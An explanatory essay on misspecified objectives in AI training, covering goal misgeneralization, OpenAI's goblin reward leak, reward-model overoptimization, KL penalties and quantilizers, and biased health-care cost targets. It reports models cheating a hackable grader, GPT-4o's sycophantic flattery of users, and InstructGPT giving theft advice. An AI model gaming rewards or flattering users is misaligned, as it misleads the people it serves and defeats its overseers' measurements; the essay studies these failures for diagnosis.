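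A low score in a new situation can also come from lack of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an agent that has to visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. When a new partner took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties it was getting, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralization, because the agent still navigated competently. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, at least after a little tuning.

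Making an agent more competent can worsen the effects of a faulty objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned model of reward. A better model of the world should reduce incompetent behavior, but if the learned reward is biased, it also helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more efficiently.

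People usually judge whether a system is pursuing a goal from its behavior. Langosco and colleagues also offer a calculation, which compares how probable the recorded path is for an agent pursuing some reward and for a policy that isn't optimizing anything. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal-directed behavior for a policy that went reliably to the wrong square, and 0.07 for one that got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly takes too much computation in large environments.

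Even when an agent is clearly pursuing the wrong goal, identifying that goal may take another experiment. The CoinRun agent could have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" fits better. But the critic, the part of the training setup that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. Anyone who had inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

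Two successful repairs changed the training situations and left the reward the same. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. The other repair was in a game that Shah and colleagues built, where an agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. After training on 25-step games, when monsters were nearly always around, the agent kept collecting shields even when every monster was gone. Training on 100-step games, which included quiet periods, fixed this. It is hard to know in advance which situations to add.

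Language models can fail like this without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknowns in an expression and then evaluated it. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

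Sometimes the training records don't show which part is at fault. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training included few harmful questions, it may have learned to be informative everywhere, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred such an answer, which would make the feedback wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed with one another on such questions. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, and an investigator could decide it only from the raters' scores on similar questions.

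Nobody knows how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The two faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, and something like that seems to have happened at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the company's own account of the goblin habit that MIRI relayed, and an unusually complete public diagnosis of a flawed reward in a product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" 52 percent.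 OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time, and a before-and-after comparison couldn't identify the cause because a new release changes many things at once.

Mentions of the creatures became even more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which added a prompt with instructions to be a playful and nerdy mentor. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin." That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the word had become more popular in general, the mentions would have been spread more evenly. But the concentration alone doesn't show that a reward was at fault, because the playful prompt could also have contributed to it, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about goblins more.

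So OpenAI examined the rewards with the help of Codex, its coding agent. It compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit. As in Ng's test, the evidence comes from the objective's own scores on competing outputs, which in this case favored creature words that nobody had asked for.

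Keeping the task the same rules out the possibility that goblins happened to appear in tasks with high scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word itself. An answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the reward was for playfulness. A stricter check would be to replace only the creature in each answer and score the answer again. OpenAI also doesn't report how large the differences in reward were, and the 76.2 percent is a share of datasets, not of answers.

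The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it couldn't directly explain why the model mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. That is plausible, but any other change in training that favored goblins everywhere would also have raised both rates. Comparing two training runs that differed only in the Nerdy reward would provide much stronger evidence, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

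In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments in which they trained much smaller models on answers that mentioned goblins. When they trained a model under the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher than under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other prompts, and one model mentioned goblins in 56 percent of answers under the training prompt and 39 percent under others.

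Earlier training mattered even more. After training under persona prompts alone, models mentioned goblins in 63.8 percent of answers under the training prompt and 0.4 percent under other prompts. When goblin training without any system prompt came first, the figures were 72.8 and 68.0 percent. A persona's habits therefore don't always spread, but they can spread widely if the model has also learned them in ordinary training.

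These models copied examples, whereas OpenAI's learned the habit from a reward, so the results may not carry over. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a model under a programmer's prompt with a grader it could cheat. The model cheated in 42 to 55 percent of answers under each of the four prompts they tried, including one that forbade cheating. A habit learned from rewards alone can therefore transfer to other prompts, at least when the training prompt is fairly ordinary.

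At OpenAI, the habit could also enter ordinary training through outputs that the company reused for fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin." It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search doesn't show how much of the habit came from this data and how much came from direct transfer.

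OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This drop is weak evidence about the reward, because removing the prompt changed the model's instructions but not its parameters. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These steps address the cause, but only in models trained afterwards.

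GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. The personality prompt can't have been responsible this time, which supports the view that the habit had become part of ordinary training. As a stopgap, OpenAI gave Codex an instruction, which can suppress a habit without removing it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the model was told never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

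The evidence is strong that the Nerdy reward favored the creatures, and reasonably good that its effects spread. It doesn't explain why the reward favored them or establish that the same reward caused the initial rise in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's account also contains no results from a model trained entirely after the repair, which would be the best test of the diagnosis.

The investigation was easier than most because anyone can search for a word. The blog post *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that other effects of a flawed reward, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools or how confident it sounds, would be much harder to notice. No count supports its guess that such leaks are far more common than the known cases suggest, but the method of comparing rewards does require a suspect feature to compare.

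### Choosing the next step

A system can fit more than one row of this table. The goblin case fits three because the reward favored the wrong outputs, the habit appeared outside the rewarded condition, and it persisted in the next model.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A better output scores higher than the system's output, in a situation like those in training | The search or training failed | Widen the search, train longer or change the algorithm, then repeat the comparison |
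| The bad output scores as high as the better one, or higher | The objective is misspecified | Compare outputs to the same task with and without the suspect feature to find which part of the objective favors it |
| Reward is high in training but low in a new situation, where the system still acts competently | Goal misgeneralization | Add training situations in which the intended and learned goals require different behavior |
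| Reward is high in training but low in a new situation, where the system gets stuck or acts at random | Its skills did not generalize | Train on more varied situations or improve the model, then check which goal it pursues |
| The behavior appears where the suspect reward never applied | Transfer from another condition, or reused outputs | Track the behavior in both conditions, search the training data, and if possible retrain without the reward |
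| The behavior persists in a new model after a repair | Training began before the repair, or old outputs remain in the data | Check the dates, filter the data and retrain; use an instruction only as a stopgap |
| Nobody knows how the objective scored similar cases in training | Undecided between wrong feedback and goal misgeneralization | Recover the original scores, or have raters judge new examples under the original instructions |

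## Whether to stop, limit or continue the optimization

A misspecified objective can still be worth optimizing for a while. Performance on the true objective often rises with the proxy score at first, and falls only once the policy reaches outputs whose proxy scores are badly wrong. A researcher who has found the fault therefore has to decide how far to optimize before repairing it. For reward models, there is enough evidence to estimate where the gains end.

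### Where the gold score peaks

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the gold measure. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold scores, scaled so that the starting policy's average was 0 and one standard deviation was 1.

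They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy's parameters never change. The KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n with natural logarithms. Reinforcement learning does change the parameters, so the researcher has to measure the KL divergence during training. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold scores well:

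best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The constant a reflects the early gains, and b reflects the damage from the proxy's errors. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method, so values fitted for best-of-n can't be used for reinforcement learning.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the score returns to 0 at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

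Suppose, with invented values, that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Six samples get about three quarters of the largest possible gain, so stopping somewhat early gives up little of it. The peak for reinforcement learning is harder to locate because it depends exponentially on a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 7.4, but if b is really 0.4, it is at about 20.

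A researcher can estimate a and b before reaching the peak. Dividing the gold score by d turns both curves into straight lines, a − bd for best-of-n and a − b log d for reinforcement learning, so a few early gold measurements are enough to fit them. If best-of-n sampling gets a gold score of 0.75 at d = 1 and 0.94 at d = 1.5, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.63. The line through them gives a ≈ 1 and b ≈ 0.25, which predicts a peak at d = 2. Real measurements are noisy, so it's better to take more than two and keep measuring during the run. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

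The simplest option is to stop at the peak and keep the version with the highest gold score. Going further requires a better proxy. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Another option is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance d in k such rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold score, if a and b stay constant across rounds. In the reinforcement learning example with b = 0.5, two rounds would raise the score at the old peak from 1.36 to 2.30, and the score would then rise to a new peak of 2.72 at twice the distance. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

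Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so an estimate from a small policy may carry over to a larger one, though this is based on only two sizes. An estimate from best-of-n won't carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL divergence to get the same improvement. These numbers also exclude the gap between the gold model's scores and what people actually want, which a real project would have to account for.

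### What later studies confirm and correct

Some newer training methods, called direct alignment algorithms, skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the preference comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with these methods. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure, the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the win rate at a given KL divergence but did not stop the over-optimization, and may have made it worse. Gold measurements are therefore still needed after one known exploit has been removed.

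Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no policy can improve U by more than

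σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term applies because a policy close to its starting point can't select very strongly. The other term applies because M comparisons include at most 2M answers and carry no information about the rest. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in step with log(pM). Twice as many comparisons then justify only about 0.7 more KL divergence. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a limit that already works than for choosing the first one.

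Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score and a curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, too close to tell apart. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. A straight line in M explained only 57 percent. More data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. The theory's bound levels off as K grows, so it doesn't explain why the gold score falls. The experiments only selected or reweighted sampled answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

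### KL penalties and rare, enormous errors

The usual limit on optimization is the KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which is equivalent to stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but if it holds, a penalty limits how far the policy moves without making optimization over that distance any safer.

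Limiting KL divergence from the starting policy may not prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the proxy if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the starting policy's rewards have a heavy tail, another policy can earn an average reward as high as you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy and not from the true objective, U, the new policy may do no better on U than the starting policy, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

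The proof works by raising the probability of a few outputs with enormous errors. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that errors above 10,000 occur once in a trillion outputs. A new policy produces such errors once in a thousand outputs and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average reward still rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence drops to about 0.0003. If errors above t had probability e⁻ᵗ, the KL divergence would be about 10 at either threshold. The penalty works in that case because it grows in proportion to the gain in reward.

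Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for errors with light tails. If those errors are independent of U, and U has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises U without limit. They therefore checked for light tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly like bell curves, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that the larger model scored unusually high. A policy that used the best one in 1 percent of its outputs would have a KL divergence of about 13 but would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search didn't cover all possible text, so a worse exploit may exist.

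Light tails seem to conflict with the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the scores fell because a reward model's errors are not independent of U. To see why independence matters, suppose U follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact except when U is between −1 and 1, where it has large errors that average zero. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and selecting harder never raises U much above 1. The proxy stops being useful even though it is unbiased at every level of U and has no heavy tail. Real reward models may have similar faults, but Kwa and colleagues do not demonstrate this. They mention that OpenAI's reward models could instead have heavier tails than the open ones.

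Before relying on a KL penalty, it makes sense to plot the proxy's scores for a large sample of outputs and read the outputs with the most extreme scores. Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce a new error if extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its reward were capped.

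### Stopping early without a gold measure

Sometimes a gold measure is too expensive to repeat throughout training. For these cases, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stopping rule that requires only an upper limit on how wrong the proxy is. They first tested how often optimizing a proxy makes the true reward rise and then fall. They generated small decision problems, such as grids and branching trees, drew pairs of random reward functions, and mixed each pair to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This shows that optimizing a wrong proxy often doesn't cause such a fall, but the percentage doesn't estimate the risk for a real project, because random reward functions are not much like the ones designers write.

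Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible lists form a solid shape with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Optimization starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When optimization reaches a face, it has to move along that face instead, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

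The rule follows from these angles. Suppose the true reward is at most θ degrees away from the proxy. A step that is φ degrees away from the proxy could then be as much as φ + θ degrees away from the true reward, and above 90 degrees the step would do harm. To rule this out, the researcher stops when

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit.

Training stops when a step gains less than half of what an unobstructed step would if θ is 30 degrees, or less than about 17 percent if θ is 10 degrees.

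In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle could fall, even though most would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds. A few expert judgments can help estimate θ, but calculating the occupancy measure for a large system takes a lot of computation. For a language model, periodic gold scores are probably the more practical way to decide when to stop.

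### Staying where the proxy works

Another approach is to keep the policy close to behavior for which the proxy is known to be reasonable. This is why *Correlated Proxies* requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. The correlation breaks down when an optimized policy does something people don't, as when the cars stopped on the highway ramp.

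Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limiting a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. If the new policy visits a state and takes an action with frequency p, and the base policy does so with frequency q, the divergence χ² is the sum of (p − q)²/q over all such pairs. Let r be the correlation, and measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. The part of the proxy that doesn't correlate with the true reward can then account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy's gain, which leaves

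true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) ÷ r.

With a correlation of r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. If the policy needed χ² = 4 to get the same proxy gain, the lower bound would be −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen. A stronger correlation allows more optimization before the bound becomes negative.

The chi-squared divergence also penalizes the policy above that the KL penalty failed to prevent. That policy raised the probability of some outputs from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, with a KL divergence of 0.02. Its chi-squared divergence is about a million, because squaring p heavily penalizes large increases in rare behavior.

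Laidlaw and colleagues also penalize differences in the occupancy measure, which includes the states that a policy reaches. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in the same state, but a slight change in steering at one moment can leave a car in a very different place afterwards. They tested both changes in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, and on a language model trained with human feedback. Penalties on the occupancy measure gave a higher true reward than penalties on actions in every setting. The chi-squared version often did better than the KL version and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. The method requires training another network to estimate the divergence, and it guarantees improvement only over the base policy, so it isn't much use without a decent one.

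A quantilizer limits optimization more simply. It ranks the actions of a base policy by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. MIRI announced Jessica Taylor's proposal in 2015, using the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. With q = 1 percent, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the base policy, so if the base policy causes a crash once in a million times, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. Its KL divergence from the base policy is log(1/q), or about 4.6 here.

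By the same calculation, expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. This limit is reassuring only if the base policy's expected harm is small, and for an action with potentially enormous consequences, a factor of 100 (at q = 0.01) may be too much. The limit also doesn't guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues studied a similar rule that accepts any output whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. With independent, sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually returned the average of U to its starting value. Making q smaller can therefore increase the possible harm while the benefit disappears.

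### Objectives that leave something out

Optimizing a proxy can do harm if the proxy omits something that matters, even if it is accurate about everything it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when continued optimization is certain to make things worse in this situation. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but a robot receives a proxy that counts only some of them. Raising any attribute uses some of a limited resource, which restricts the possible combinations.

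A system that recommends content illustrates the model. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, none can go below zero, and the optimizer takes resources equally from the two omitted attributes.

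| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimizer corrects a real imbalance, and U rises from 16 to 20. But it keeps moving resources until the omitted attributes have none, and U ends below 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because any resources left there could still be used to raise the proxy.

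Ending at the minimum isn't necessarily a disaster. In the example, the floor of zero limits the loss. The main theorem gives the condition under which the loss is unlimited. It assumes that U and the resource limit both increase strictly and continuously with every attribute, and that the robot pushes the proxy to its highest possible value. The condition is that, within the resource limit, keeping U above any given level confines every attribute to a finite range, so gains elsewhere can't make up for a large enough loss in one attribute. If this holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy pushes U below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also shows that if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy exists that need not push U that low.

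I expect the assumption of strict trade-offs to fail fairly often in practice, since some improvements can be made without sacrificing anything people care about. Real training also stops well before the proxy reaches its maximum. The theorem is most relevant to a system that optimizes one fixed measure for years, as a recommendation system might. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest avoiding the loss either by limiting the system's effect on attributes that the proxy leaves out or by letting people revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the example, once diversity began to fall, people could add it to the proxy.

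### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

OpenAI faced this kind of decision in April 2025, when it had to choose whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained the update, why it released it and what went wrong. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fueling their anger or encouraging impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model praised virtually any idea, and that users complained it supported delusions and destructive plans.

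OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once. This one added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, and the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the effect worse.

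The GPT-4o update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. In A/B tests, which compare a small group of users given the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like it. The evidence against release was less definite. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release evaluations measured it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

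OpenAI gave the A/B tests too much weight. Their metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test that counts such ratings then shows an improvement. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were closer to a gold measure because they didn't depend on the quantity OpenAI had just optimized.

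The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it had an earlier version ready, but by then the update had reached a product that 500 million people used every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

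Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and said it would improve its other evaluations and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users opt in to testing certain updates before launch, and to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. The sycophancy tests address only the fault OpenAI had already found. Treating testers' doubts as grounds to stop a launch could catch faults that nobody has thought to measure, but only if the company is willing to delay a model its users appear to like.

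## Checking that the right quantity is being predicted or rewarded

Closing a loophole or stopping the optimization at the right point helps only if the objective measures roughly the right thing. Teams usually choose the quantity to predict or reward early on. A mistake in that choice is hard to notice later because the routine tests all use the chosen quantity as the correct answer.

### The right answer to the wrong problem

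Statistics courses teach two kinds of error in hypothesis testing, rejecting a true hypothesis and failing to reject a false one. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem."

Kimball's examples come from consulting. In one, an engineer brought a statistician 19 particle diameters, explained that his method couldn't detect anything smaller than 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance. The statistician gave him a paper on truncated normal distributions, which answers that question. But the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage of them were larger than each of 19 fixed diameters. His data were the percentages, not the diameters, and they needed a different method. The mistake was discovered only because one of his results fell far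 outside the range of a table in the paper. Kimball blames such errors on poor communication. He adds that there must be many others, since the only known cases are the ones someone corrected.

With a predictive model, there is usually no such warning. The magazine Significance describes two approximations, a distinction it attributes to the statistician George Box. The big approximation is replacing the problem you want to solve with one you can state mathematically, and the small one is made in solving the stated problem. Accuracy on held-out data measures only the small approximation.

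Let T be what the decision maker wants to know, Y the recorded target variable, and f(X) the model's prediction from the available information X. Training and testing both compare f(X) with Y, so T never enters the calculation. If Y = T + D, where D is some distortion, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is

average of T given X + average of D given X.

When medical cost is used as a proxy for illness, a more accurate cost model also reproduces the distortions in cost more closely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that group A patients generate $2,000 in medical costs per illness, while group B patients generate $1,500 because they have less access to care. A perfect cost model ranks a group A patient with four illnesses ($8,000) above a group B patient with five ($7,500). A cruder model that assumes $1,750 per illness for everyone predicts $7,000 and $8,750, which correctly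 ranks the sicker patient first. Making the cruder model better at predicting cost would therefore make it worse at identifying the sicker patient.

### Health-care costs in place of health needs

Something very similar happened in American hospitals. Many health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. This help is expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affects millions of patients. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost, and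 asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the patients' algorithm scores, later costs, and health records that included diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure. They could therefore compare the scores with costs, which the algorithm predicted, and with health, which the program was meant to address.

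Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

But the algorithm accurately predicted costs, its actual objective, for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed almost no racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients had costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

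Both results can hold because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the spending on their care went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transportation, work and child care, and to distrust and discrimination. Leaving race out of the inputs couldn't fix this because the distortion was in the target variable.

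To estimate the effect on selection, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, stopping when the next pair to be swapped were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A repaired algorithm probably couldn't achieve this much, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict, and only replaced White patients with Black ones.

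The retraining experiment better shows what changing the target can do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data, using the same method and again excluding race. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients in the remaining third of the data whom each model placed at or above its 97th percentile.

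| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the group nearly doubles between the first row and the last, even though all three models find patients with high costs and poor health and any of them might look acceptable on conventional measures. The model trained on chronic conditions captures about three quarters of the total costs that the cost model captures, and almost all of the avoidable costs.

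Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

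Avoidable costs would have been a better target, even for a health system that cared only about money. Programs like this one mostly work by preventing medical crises, and they raise some other costs, such as primary care. Predicting costs was still an understandable choice, because the program was partly meant to save money and an industry comparison of ten widely used algorithms judged them by how well they predicted cost.

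### What a measurement leaves out and lets in

Health need is what Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call a construct, a quantity that no one can observe directly. Other examples are socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending. To use a construct, a team has to choose things it can observe and assume a relationship between them and the construct, which Jacobs and Wallach call a measurement model. They argue that computer scientists often treat a construct and its measurement as the same thing, which makes any mismatch hard to see.

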